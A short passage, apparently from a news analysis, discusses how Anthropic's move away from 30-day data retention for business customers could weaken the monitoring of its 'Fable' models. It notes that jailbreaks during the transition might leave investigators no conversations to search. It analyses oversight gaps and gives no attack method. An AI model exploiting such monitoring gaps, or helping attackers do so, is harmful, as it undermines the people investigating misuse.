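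Another change could weaken the monitoring on which Anthropic's premise depends. Anthropic has designed a system to replace the 30-day retention of customers' data. Under this system, business customers store the data themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use both Fable models with no data retention. These customers are probably less likely than anonymous users to plan an attack, and the real-time classifiers still apply to them. But if an attacker takes over one of their accounts and jailbreaks a model during the transition, investigators who learn of it later may have no conversations to search.
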